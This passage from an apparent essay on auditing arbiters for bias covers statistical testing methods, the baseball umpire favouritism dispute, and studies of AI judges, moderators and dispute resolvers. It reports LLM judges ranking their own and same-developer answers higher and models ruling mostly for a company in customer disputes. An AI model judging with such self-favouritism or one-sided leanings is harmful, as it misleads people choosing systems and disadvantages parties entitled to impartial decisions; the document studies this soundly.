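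High agreement between judges isn't enough to show shared error, because good judges scoring the same work should give similar scores. This weakens the inference in *RoPoLL* (2026), which reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the scores of 13 judges and concludes that even a very large panel would be worth two votes or fewer.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, looked only at mistakes. They gave 18 models multiple-choice questions and, for each pair of models, estimated how hard each question was from how often the other models got it wrong. They then tested whether the pair failed together, or chose the same wrong option, more often than the difficulty of the questions would predict. Many pairs did, including pairs of models from different developers.

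Three of the models then judged the others' answers. The more errors a judge shared with a model, the less reliable its approvals of that model's answers tended to be, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. This comes close to favouritism, since a judge that tends to make the same errors as a model will approve more of its wrong answers. However, a weak model also has more wrong answers to approve, which could explain part of the correlation. Giving less weight to judges with shared errors raised the panel's accuracy from 84.7% to 88.2%, but weighting judges by their accuracy alone gave 88.1%.

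None of these studies directly measured whether different models favour the same party. An auditor can estimate this by running the same name swaps on every model on a panel and checking whether the gaps are in the same direction.

### Testing many groups

If an arbiter is neutral towards 20 groups and the tests are independent, an auditor who tests each group at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Bonferroni's correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's procedure gives the same protection and misses fewer real biases. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

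Suppose tests on five groups give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.038 and 0.300. Four are below 0.05. Holm's thresholds are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so his procedure flags the first two groups and stops at the third. Bonferroni would flag only the first. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags, would flag four. It is a reasonable way to decide which groups to investigate further, but a weak basis for a public accusation.

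The correction has to cover every test the auditor ran, including those with unremarkable results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies it to all comparisons by default so that users can't correct only for the ones they report. The stricter threshold also means the auditor needs more decisions. With five groups, the first threshold in Holm's method is 1%, which raises the constant in Lehr's rule from 16 to 23.5.

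### Watching a live system

Repeated testing over time also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an operator tests each week's new decisions at the 5% level, a neutral arbiter has a 93% chance of setting off at least one alarm within a year. Testing all the accumulated data each time raises the chance less, but it still reaches about 19% after ten tests.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that stays valid however often the auditor looks. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the arbiter favours A. For each new pair of equally deserving claims, one from each side, the wealth changes to

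new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × (A's result − B's result))

where a result is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. With a stake of 0.2, the wealth grows by 20% when only A wins, shrinks by 20% when only B wins, and otherwise stays the same. If the arbiter is neutral, the gambler can't expect to make money, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and raise the alarm at 20.

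If the arbiter approves 55% of A's claims and 45% of B's, this gambler reaches 20 after roughly 300 pairs on average. A fixed-size test needs 400 claims per party for 80% power. The comparison slightly favours the gambler, because 0.2 is close to the best stake for that gap. In practice the auditor doesn't know the gap, so Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake after each pair using earlier results, with a negative stake betting on B. Small biases still take many decisions to detect, since halving the gap at least quadruples the expected number of pairs.

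Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on models trained with credit, census and insurance data. For comparison, testing batch after batch without a correction produced far too many false alarms. Halving the permitted error rate with each new batch mostly fixed that, but the corrected test usually took longer than the betting test to detect a real gap. The betting test also kept working when they replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, which matters for AI arbiters because operators update them. The betting test may miss a bias that appears only briefly.

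Operators who prefer a running estimate to an alarm face a similar choice. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes monitors whose estimate is probably right at any one moment from monitors whose estimates are probably right throughout the whole run. An operator who watches a dashboard and acts when the estimate looks bad needs the second kind.

### Showing that an arbiter is nearly impartial

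A test that finds no significant bias may have been too small to detect one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that a compressed model is as good as the original: "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable." Very large samples, by contrast, make even trivial biases statistically significant.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the arbiter's bias exceeds the largest amount the auditor will tolerate, which is fixed in advance. It usually combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One checks whether the data rule out a bias beyond the tolerance in A's favour, and the other does the same for B. The arbiter passes both if the 90% confidence interval for its bias lies wholly inside the tolerance. A 90% interval leaves a 5% risk at each end, but the overall risk of wrongly passing an arbiter is still at most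 5%, because its true bias can exceed the tolerance in only one direction.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, turn this into three verdicts. The arbiter passes if the interval is wholly inside the tolerance and fails if it is wholly outside. Otherwise there is insufficient information. Here are four invented audits with approval rates near 50% and a tolerance of 2 points either way:

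| Cases per party | Observed gap | 90% interval | Significant bias? | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.0 points | −4.8 to 6.8 | No | Insufficient information |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | −0.7 to 1.7 | No | Pass |
| 100,000 | 0.8 points | 0.4 to 1.2 | Yes | Pass |
| 10,000 | 4.0 points | 2.8 to 5.2 | Yes | Fail |

An ordinary test gives the first two arbiters the same result, although the first could have a bias of 6 points. It also flags the third, whose bias is real but well within the tolerance.

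Proving near-impartiality takes at least as much data as detecting bias. For an exactly neutral arbiter to have an 80% chance of passing, the test needs about 17 × *p*(1−*p*) / tolerance² cases per party. With rates near 50% and a tolerance of 1 percentage point, that is about 43,000 cases per party. If the arbiter has a real bias of half a point, the test needs about 124,000, because the true bias is then only half a point from the tolerance limit.

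The auditor can also let the reader choose the tolerance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, gives the tightest margin its data support instead of a verdict. That margin would be 1.7 points for the second audit in the table and 1.2 points for the third.

### Who should set the tolerance?

When the interval includes the tolerance, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Huang and Hooker put it on the firm, because the firm controls the system, so an uncertain result is not a pass. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, also consider a regulator who wants to certify a violation. The regulator must then show that the bias exceeds the tolerance, so an uncertain result is not enough. For early warnings, they propose more sensitive tests that produce more false alarms. A regulator could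 sensibly use an early warning to demand more data and reserve penalties for certified violations.

The size of the tolerance can matter more than the statistics. Huang and Hooker analysed car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois, comparing zip codes where most residents were not white with white ones of similar risk. The company with the smallest gap charged about 9% more in the minority areas. It would pass under the 80% warning level for hiring, but it fails under a 5% limit on price gaps from a draft Colorado rule. (The data cover one driver profile and only rough controls for risk, so they illustrate the method better than they judge the companies.)

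The right tolerance depends on how much harm a wrong decision does and how hard it would be to do better, so no formula can supply it. The operator shouldn't choose it alone, since a loose tolerance is easier to meet, and nobody should choose it after seeing the results. Legislators or regulators should set it for public decisions. In private arbitration, both kinds of party should have to agree to it, because a bias that helps one side hurts the other.

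Whoever decides how small a bias the test should detect should convert that percentage into outcomes. A one-point bias changes 10,000 verdicts in a million disputes. If it favours insurers and $500 is at stake in each dispute, it moves $5 million from policyholders, who mostly appear once, to companies that appear thousands of times. Yet each policyholder's chance of winning falls by only one point, which hardly anyone would notice or think worth contesting.

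At a marketplace with 2,000 refund disputes a year, a one-point tolerance would allow only 20 changed verdicts annually, which may well be acceptable. But the marketplace couldn't show from its own records that its arbiter met the standard. Even an exactly neutral arbiter would need about 21,000 disputes, more than ten years' worth, to have an 80% chance of passing. The marketplace would have to run test cases through the model instead.

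## Why do studies of the same arbiters disagree?

Analysts may be unable to settle whether an arbiter is partial even with millions of decisions, because they still have to choose how to compare those decisions. Since 2007, researchers have disagreed about whether American baseball umpires favour pitchers of their own race or ethnicity, even though much of their data covers the same pitches.

The dispute began with Parsons and colleagues, who found an overall gap of 0.27 percentage points for the 2004 to 2006 seasons, but the gap was not statistically significant. They looked for a larger gap where scrutiny was low, because favouritism is riskier for an umpire when someone is checking the calls.

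### Cameras in 11 ballparks

In 2003 the league installed QuesTec, a four-camera system that recorded the location of each pitch, in 11 of its 30 ballparks. If more than 10% of an umpire's calls differed from the cameras' record, the league reviewed the umpire's work, and an umpire who did poorly in the review could miss out on a promotion or a place in the playoffs. Nearly all umpires worked both with and without the cameras.

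In ballparks without QuesTec, umpires called 0.63 points more strikes for pitchers of their own group (p = 0.015). In ballparks with it, they called 0.35 points fewer, which was not significant. Because a significant result in only one set of ballparks doesn't prove that the two sets differ, Parsons and colleagues also tested the difference directly and found that it was significant, at almost a full point.

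Two other measures of scrutiny gave similar results. The favouritism appeared in poorly attended games but not in well-attended ones. It also appeared on pitches that couldn't end the batter's turn (0.46 points, p = 0.03) but not on those that could. After adding the 2007 and 2008 seasons, Parsons and colleagues again found the favouritism mainly when scrutiny was low.

### One baseline or two?

*Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires* (Tainsky, Mills and Winfree, 2012) studied 8.3 million pitches from 1997 to 2008 and found little evidence of favouritism. In the raw data, pitchers got more strikes from umpires of their own group. But White pitchers throw more strikes on average and usually face a White umpire, and the gap disappeared once the analysis gave each pitcher his own baseline.

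Tainsky and colleagues also reanalysed the original data, which Parsons had shared with them. They traced most of the disagreement to Parsons and colleagues' decision to give every pitcher, batter and umpire two fixed effects, one for ballparks with QuesTec and one for the rest. When Tainsky and colleagues gave each person only one, the QuesTec result was no longer significant.

Using a single baseline for each pitcher assumes that, favouritism aside, the cameras change every pitcher's share of called strikes by the same amount. Using two baselines, one for QuesTec ballparks and one for the rest, removes that assumption. The regression then estimates favouritism only from comparisons within each type of ballpark.

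This matters because White umpires made 91% of the calls, so White pitchers nearly always matched the umpire and other pitchers rarely did. Suppose every umpire is neutral, but White pitchers respond to the cameras by aiming nearer the middle of the strike zone, while Hispanic pitchers don't change:

| Share of called pitches that are strikes | Without cameras | With cameras |
|---|---|---|
| White pitchers, any umpire | 32% | 33% |
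| Hispanic pitchers, any umpire | 31% | 31% |

The regression finds no favouritism when it has two baselines, because no pitcher's results depend on the umpire. If it has only one baseline, it attributes most of the extra point to the match between pitcher and umpire, because strikes rose only for the pitchers who usually match the umpire. Such an error could hide real favouritism or make it appear where there is none.

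The second baseline makes the estimate less precise. It rules out comparing how White and minority pitchers changed between ballparks, so most of the evidence must come from the few games with a minority umpire. In the original data, the standard error of the QuesTec effect rises from 0.16 to 0.36 points.

Parsons and colleagues gave each player two baselines because pitchers might change their approach when cameras are monitoring the umpire. Tom Glavine, a pitcher who relied on the edges of the strike zone, had publicly complained that the QuesTec camera system forced him to change his. Tainsky and colleagues object that using two baselines per player discards information. They also call the choice selective, because pitchers adapt to the count of balls and strikes too, yet Parsons and colleagues did not use a separate baseline for each count. Michael Wenz, who reviewed the dispute for Baseball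 Prospectus, found it quite possible that players and umpires had adjusted to the cameras in different ways.

The data give some support to the second baseline. If one baseline were enough, the two methods' estimates should differ only by chance, typically by about 0.3 points given their standard errors. They actually differ by 0.85 points. This rough check treats pitches as independent, so it probably overstates the evidence.

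Tainsky and colleagues ran the full model 24 times in all. They used one baseline or two, put one umpire in either of two ethnic groups, and tried six versions of the data, which corrected problems such as pitchers with more than one identification number. These are the ranges of the estimates, in percentage points, with the number significant at the 5% level:

| Estimate | One baseline (12 runs) | Two baselines (12 runs) |
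|---|---|---|
| Extra strikes for a match when scrutiny is low | 0.37 to 0.61 (12) | 0.58 to 0.95 (12) |
| Change with QuesTec | −0.16 to −0.21 (0) | −0.76 to −1.08 (12) |
| Change in well-attended games | −0.23 to −0.33 (7) | −0.27 to −0.36 (10) |
| Change when the pitch could end the batter's turn | −0.55 to −0.59 (12) | −0.56 to −0.60 (12) |

Tainsky and colleagues write that the attendance result also loses significance with one baseline, but in their table it does so in only five of the 12 runs. The result for pitches that could end the batter's turn remains significant in every run. The reanalysis therefore weakens the evidence from the cameras much more than the other evidence.

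Other seasons offer less support for the original finding. In the 1997 to 2008 data, Tainsky and colleagues estimate that a match lowered the share of called strikes by 0.15 percentage points in ballparks without QuesTec. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.2, which excludes the original estimate of 0.63. But this regression used one baseline per pitcher and did not control for the count or the batter, and its data overlap with the original seasons.

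According to Baseball Prospectus, Jeff Hamrick and John Rasp studied more than 13 million pitches from 1989 to 2010. They looked for combined effects of the umpire's race, the player's race and the level of scrutiny, which would appear if umpires favoured their own group only when few people were watching. None was significant in their full model, but they did not publish the estimates, so readers can't tell whether the effects were close to zero or just imprecisely estimated. Hamrick and Rasp also found that Latin umpires called fewer strikes when QuesTec was present, whoever was pitching. Researchers using a simpler model could mistake a habit like this for favouritism.

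### Eight minority umpires

The original study had 85 White umpires, five Black and three Hispanic. Black umpires made only 1,765 calls on Black pitchers, far too few to detect a gap of half a point. A million pitches therefore provide much less evidence about racial favouritism than their number suggests.

In *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?*, written for the Society for American Baseball Research, Birnbaum (2010) showed that a finding of bias can depend on a few umpires. He roughly reconstructed the data for games with small crowds and found a gap of 0.76 points (p = 0.04). The result was no longer significant when he removed either the Hispanic umpire who most favoured Hispanic pitchers or the Black umpire who most favoured Black pitchers. When he removed the three most favourable minority umpires, the gap almost vanished.

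Removing the most extreme umpires from only one end is a harsh test, because it shrinks almost any average. A fairer test would remove each umpire in turn, including those who leaned the other way. But Birnbaum is right that the data can't show whether umpires in general share the bias.

He also questioned the assumption that White, Black and Hispanic umpires all favour their own group equally. Under that assumption, favouritism added 2,891 strikes in his data, nearly all of them for White pitchers. When he instead assumed that only minority umpires were partial, 106 changed calls explained the pattern, and minority pitchers gained from them overall. As with the NBA crews, the match effect alone can't show which officials are partial.

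Researchers also disagree about which racial or ethnic group an umpire belongs to. Parsons and colleagues classified Laz Diaz as Black, while Tainsky and colleagues classified him as Hispanic after looking into his background. In their data, he made about a quarter of all calls by Black umpires if he is counted as Black, and a third of all calls by Hispanic umpires if he is counted as Hispanic. Reclassifying him lowers the low-scrutiny estimate in the original model from 0.89 to 0.68 points, though it remains significant. Parsons and colleagues argue that classification mistakes would only weaken their results. That is usually true when there are many random mistakes, but with eight minority umpires, a single mistake could move the estimate either way.

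The overall effect was also not significant, so the case depends on subsets of the data. Parsons and colleagues also examined the closeness of the game, the umpire's experience, the race of batters and catchers, and the ethnic makeup of the city, and each extra test added another chance of a false positive. But their theory predicted where the effect should appear, and results from three quite different measures of scrutiny fit that prediction. Some favouritism in less scrutinised calls seems more likely than not for those seasons, but its size and source remain uncertain.

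### The same choices in an audit of AI

An auditor of LLM judges faces similar choices, such as the order in which the judge reads two answers. Suppose A's answer wins 64% of comparisons when it comes first and 46% when it comes second. The average is 55%, a tilt of 5 points towards A. Position bias, a preference for an answer because of its place, is half of the 18-point difference, or 9 points. An auditor who always put A first would report a tilt of 14 points.

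In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found almost no position bias when five judges compared identical answers. That is a weak test, because a judge can call identical answers a tie and still be influenced by position when the answers differ. In the first version of the study, the answer with headings, lists and other formatting always came first, and judges seemed to strongly prefer it, with scores of 0.76 to 0.92 on a scale from −1 to 1. When Soumik added the reverse order, the scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.76.

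The revision also changed the conclusion about length. The first version reported that all five judges preferred shorter answers. In the revised version, three preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. The earlier scores depended on an answer's position, even though the longer answer was not always in the same position. The two versions therefore disagree because of a mistake, not because they used different defensible methods.

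Defensible analyses of the same data can give different results. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges rated selections made by themselves and by other models. An analysis of all ten found some self-preference. However, two of the judges hardly distinguished good selections from bad and gave inflated ratings. When the researchers excluded those two, no sign of self-preference remained. They then restored both judges but allowed the amount of self-preference to vary from judge to judge, and again found no significant effect on average. Some judges may still favour their own selections, because the estimates varied substantially between judges.

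The choice of baseline can matter just as much. When Roytburg and colleagues used substitute answers as the baseline, only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference remained significant.

The choice of scoring scale can also affect the result. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), changing only the scale shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points when models rated sentences. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* measured self-preference in medical answers with scores, ranks and win rates, and the three measures gave different results for the same judges. Its main analysis used ranks, because half a point from a generous judge doesn't mean the same as half a point from a strict one. Correcting that analysis for the order of the answers made no difference.

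Wording matters even when the overall result looks stable. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare the answers of two models to 500 coding and maths prompts. A score above 50 meant that the judge favoured GPT-4.1 mini over o3-mini:

| Instructions | Average score | Prompts with a different outcome from the default |
|---|---|---|
| Default, run again unchanged | 53.5 | 21.2% |
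| Put accuracy first | 53.0 | 26.9% |
| Give only the verdict, without reasoning | 49.4 | 41.6% |

Instructions that put accuracy first hardly moved the score, but they changed more than a quarter of the outcomes. Repeating the default instructions changed about a fifth, so most of those changes would have happened anyway. Asking for the verdict alone moved GPT-4.1 mini from slightly ahead to slightly behind, though its score of 49.4 is close to a draw. It also raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%, so an auditor who dropped ties would have discarded very different sets of prompts under the two instructions.

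How an auditor creates ties also affects the results. A common method is to record a tie whenever a judge picks a different winner after the order of the answers is swapped. Soumik found that this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points on MT-Bench, where people had also called many ties. It lowered the accuracy of three other judges by 6.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, where one answer is always clearly better and a tie is therefore always wrong.

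An auditor has to choose a judge model and keep using the same version. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that switching models could change leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, even though accuracy seldom changed much. Soumik requested some judges by names that a developer can redirect to a newer version, so a later researcher might unknowingly test a different model. Yorke avoided this in the main experiment by requesting a specific dated version of GPT-4.1.

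### Preregistration, specification curves and fresh data

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, data and analysis before seeing the results. If Parsons and colleagues had registered their three comparisons of scrutiny, readers would know the researchers hadn't picked them from a longer list. The plan for an AI audit should specify the prompts, the order of the answers, the scoring scale, the model version, the treatment of ties and any reason for excluding a judge.

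A preregistered plan can still be flawed. For example, a regression with one baseline per pitcher would be wrong if White and minority pitchers reacted differently to the cameras. Preregistration is also easier to abuse in studies of AI than in studies of baseball, because a researcher can privately run many tests on a public model and then register the one that gave the desired result.

A specification curve shows how much the choice of method affects the result. The researcher runs every reasonable combination of choices and plots the estimates from smallest to largest. The 24 runs by Tainsky and colleagues amount to a small specification curve. Awuni and colleagues did something similar with 72 alternative analyses. All 72 found family preference, so readers can be more confident that no single choice produced it.

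A specification curve can't show which method is right. The QuesTec effect was significant in half of the 24 runs only because half of them used two baselines. Adding more runs with one baseline would have lowered that share without new evidence. All 24 runs also relied on the same few minority umpires.

For AI audits, Yorke recommends choosing a few alternative sets of instructions in advance and running each one twice, to separate the effect of the wording from random variation. An audit can use more wordings without collecting more responses. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) tested eight models for stereotypes with 401 prompt templates. They then simulated smaller audits, all with the same number of responses, and compared them with a broad reference set. Audits that used a single template missed the reference score by 10.6 points on average, while those that sampled at random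 from all the conditions missed it by 1.9. The single-template audits also ranked 21% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 5% for random sampling.

Held-out confirmation guards against patterns that exist only in the data where someone found them. The researcher sets some cases aside, settles on an analysis using the others, then runs it once on the cases set aside. Birnbaum similarly proposed repeating the original umpire study on the 2000 to 2003 seasons.

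A study that uses new data can still repeat an earlier study's mistake. If White pitchers adapted to the cameras differently from other pitchers in every season, a regression with one baseline would be wrong each time. The arbiter's situation may also change. By 2008 a newer system was publicly recording pitch locations, so later seasons no longer offer the same contrast between watched and unwatched umpires. Someone auditing an AI arbiter can avoid this second problem by setting cases aside before the first run and later testing the same version of the model on them.

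## What has been found in AI graders, moderators and dispute resolvers?

The most detailed recent evidence of favouritism comes from medicine. Doctors can't read thousands of answers from every new model, so researchers increasingly use LLM judges to compare AI systems that answer clinical questions. If those judges favour their own answers, a hospital could choose the wrong system.

### Medical answers

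*The Judge Is Not Impartial* tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen line. Each model answered 620 questions that practising American physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a clinical information platform. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. The main measure is

rank bias = average place from the other seven judges − place from the answer's own judge

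As in Awuni and colleagues' column-wise score, the answer stays the same and only the judge changes. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The published averages imply these places, where 1 is best:

| Model | Average place from its own judge | Average place from the other seven | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
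| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers near the top of the field, while the other judges placed them in the middle. This matters because OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarks, according to a review the study cites.

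Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so any one of these judges may be right about its own work, but they can't all be right. The places from first to eighth add up to 36, but the places the judges gave their own answers add up to about 27.5. The judges therefore overrated themselves by about one place on average, however good the answers really were.

The study concludes that self-preference depends on the judge and not on the quality of its answers, partly because Claude Opus 5 wrote the best answers but had only the fourth-largest bias. That comparison is weak because the other judges already placed Opus second on average, so it could raise itself by only about one place, while Sol could rise by nearly four. Opus ranked itself that one place higher almost every time.

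Judges also favoured the other model from their own developer. They ranked their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. According to the study, this average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so the two kinds of preference can't be separated. But if judges favoured only their own answers, averaging in their sibling's answers would have roughly halved the figure. Combining the two published averages suggests that judges raised their own answers by about 1.4 places and their sibling's by about 1.2, compared with judges from other families. Having a model's answers judged by another model from the same developer therefore adds little independence to a benchmark.

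Hiding the models' names doesn't solve the problem either. When the judges ranked the answers to 200 of the questions again with every name visible, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The judges must have been responding mainly to the answers themselves, perhaps to their style or the kind of evidence they cite.

Scores would have been misleading, because a strict judge can favour its own answers by marking them down less than everyone else's. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 5, than the other judges did, but ranked them above 93.7% of their competitors.

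The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations. Each model played the doctor in 200 teaching cases, with a separate model as the patient, and the judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. They placed their own conversations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than the other judges did, with no clear trend as the conversations grew longer. The judges' win rates did change, however. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own conversations above 72.6% of competitors after two turns but only 29.9% after eight, because its work fell from first place overall to last. It still placed its own conversations about 0.4 places higher than the other judges did, a bias that could not be seen from its win rate alone.

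### Job applications written by AI

Employers may face the same problem when applicants write with one model and another model screens their applications. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) reports that Xu and colleagues (2025) studied 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations and found that LLMs favoured applications written by a model from their own family, regardless of quality. The bias ranged from 67% to 82% and was largest for GPT-4o, now an old model.

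Dussert does not specify the baseline for those percentages, so they are easy to misread. If 82% is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the application written by a model from its own family, a neutral judge would score 50%, and the excess is 32 points. If 82% is the difference between two selection rates, a neutral judge would score zero, and the bias is much larger. It also matters whether a person or another model wrote the competing application, because the judge might favour AI-written text in general rather than text from its own family. Until those points are clear, the figures aren't comparable with the 6.7-point lift in Awuni and colleagues' panel.

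Another difficulty is that an AI-written application may be clearer. A good test would have several models write up the same facts about each applicant and have every model judge every version.

The usual checks on hiring tools could miss this kind of favouritism because it helps applicants who used the same model as the employer, whatever their race or sex. The selection ratios that New York City requires employers to publish would not reveal it unless some groups used that model more than others.

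### Essays and online posts

In essay marking, the groups that matter are often defined by language background, ethnicity or dialect. Sunkavalli found differences in strictness, but these don't show whether a model treats such groups differently. To find out, an auditor has to check whether the model's marks fall further below human marks for one group than for another.

Human markers could also cause such a gap by making allowances for people writing in a second language. The auditor can check this by having an editor correct the grammar and spelling of some essays without changing their arguments, then having the model mark both versions. The marks for grammar should rise. If the marks for use of evidence rise as well, language is probably affecting a criterion that should be separate. The editor may have made the argument easier to follow, so the auditor should also ask people whether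 the evidence seems stronger in the corrected version.

Moderation is harder to audit because groups may break the rules at different rates. Independent reviewers can estimate those rates from a random sample of posts, but they may have political preferences too. Auditors can guard against this by using equal numbers of reviewers from each side, hiding the accounts' names, and reporting results separately for posts on which the two sides agree. When posts are in a dialect, the reviewers should include people who speak it, since others may mistake an ordinary expression for an insult.

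Fact-checking adds another selection problem. A model that rates 60% of one party's claims false and 40% of the other's may have received weaker claims from the first party. The auditor therefore has to draw claims from both parties in the same way, for example from every speech in the same debate, before comparing the ratings.

Experiments by Temkit and by Germani and Spitale suggest that earlier verdicts and an author's nationality could sway an AI moderator, but they did not measure how often one in actual use treats one group worse than another.

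A model that enforces rules can be erratic even without favouritism. Dussert had four small models check 49 exchanges with AI systems against rules on subjects such as data protection and accessibility. The models agreed with the human annotations 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered one model's agreement by up to 25 percentage points. These models are small enough to run on a laptop, so larger ones may do much better.

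### Ninety-nine disputes with a cryptocurrency exchange

Researchers have tested current language models on real disputes. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer complaints to Kleros, a platform where randomly selected members of the public act as jurors. Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean, who all hold positions at Kleros, describe in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* how models handled 99 of these complaints. The models received the same decision rules as the jurors.

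| Model | Customer wins | Company wins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

The differences between the three models are probably real, but all three ruled for the company in most cases, so Ast and colleagues' conclusion that different models can have opposite leanings is too strong. The two Claude versions disagreed on 11 cases, and the newer one ruled for the company in ten of them. If the update had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 85 tries. ChatGPT ruled for the customer in three cases and the older Claude did so in 14, a gap that would also be unlikely by chance, however much the two sets of cases overlapped.

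The update therefore raised the company's share of wins by about 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3 to 15. One changed case concerned a charge of about $60 on a card dormant since 2022. The company had produced no evidence that the customer had authorised the payment. The older version treated this as a strong sign of fraud and ruled for the customer. The newer version also found the company's defence weak, but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim.

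Both rulings are defensible, so the results don't show which version was right. They also don't show that either version favours companies as such. The customer brought the claim in these disputes, so a model that demanded more proof from claimants would produce the same table as one that favoured the company. An auditor could separate the two with cases in which the company is the claimant, such as an attempt to recover money it paid to a customer by mistake. A model that was merely strict about proof would then rule for customers more often.

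The difference between a strict model and a biased one may hardly matter to customers. If every claim under a contract comes from a customer, a company gains as much by choosing a stricter model as by choosing a biased one. Wolters Kluwer points out that companies therefore have an incentive to name a favourable model in their contracts. Even naming a neutral model may not help for long, because the developer can replace it with a version that decides differently.

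Ast and colleagues recommend using large panels of models to average out individual leanings, but their own data show the limits of this. The two Claude versions agreed on four customer wins, and ChatGPT ruled for the customer in only three cases. A majority vote of the three models would therefore have given customers between four and seven wins, at most half as many as Claude Opus 4.7 alone gave them. Kleros sells dispute resolution by panels of jurors, so its researchers have a commercial interest in the idea.

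### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body that administers private arbitration, launched the AI Arbitrator, which uses a language model in AAA proceedings. The AI Arbitrator was first offered for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. According to AAA's *AI Arbitrator*, the service now also covers commercial disputes of this kind. Both parties must agree to use it.

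The parties upload their arguments and evidence, then check the system's summaries of the case. The system analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary, and issues the final award. The parties never see the draft or the analysis of the issues, so they can't tell how much of the decision came from the arbitrator.

Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The AAA plans to extend it further, and Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* mentions consumer and employment cases. Hidden partiality would matter more in those cases, because a large company may appear in hundreds of disputes and each customer or employee in only one. JAMS, a rival provider, offered only an AI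 transcription service and guidelines for cases about AI.

The AAA tests its system. AAA's *AI Arbitrator* (2026), a statement about safeguards, mentions evaluations for potential bias. AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a presentation to a United Nations trade-law body, describes a comparison with completed cases before the launch. The benchmark was "human parity", meaning performance as good as that of human arbitrators. Neither document gives results by type of party.

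Matching human decisions is a reasonable test of accuracy but a poor test of impartiality, because a model can match them by copying human bias. The AAA trained the system on its own past construction awards, as AAA-ICDR (2025) explained at the launch, and on examples labelled by experts. If past arbitrators had ruled for contractors in 55% of close disputes with equally deserving property owners, a model that learned to do the same would match the completed cases perfectly and pass the test while still favouring contractors.

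The human arbitrator may not remove such favouritism either. The law firm Travers Smith warns of automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion. Even careful review wouldn't help if the system favours contractors only in close calls, because each draft would be defensible.

The AAA could measure this by taking a random sample of files and having one arbitrator decide each file with the draft and another without it. If contractors won 57% of the time with the draft and 52% without it, the draft would be influencing results. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes a thousand or more files, which may be more than the service handles for some time. Completed cases are a better source because the AAA has administered more than eight million disputes of all kinds since 1926. It could take construction cases that it left out of training, run them through the system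 before and after swapping the parties' names, and report the results separately for contractors and owners.

Outsiders may be able to run a small version of this test. The AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, which predicts an outcome from one party's submission. A law firm could submit the same file several times under different company names, if the terms of use allow it. However, the simulator may not behave like the AI Arbitrator, which receives both parties' submissions.

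### The award set aside in Quebec

Courts have begun to limit arbitrators' use of AI, though so far not because of favouritism. On 22 April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

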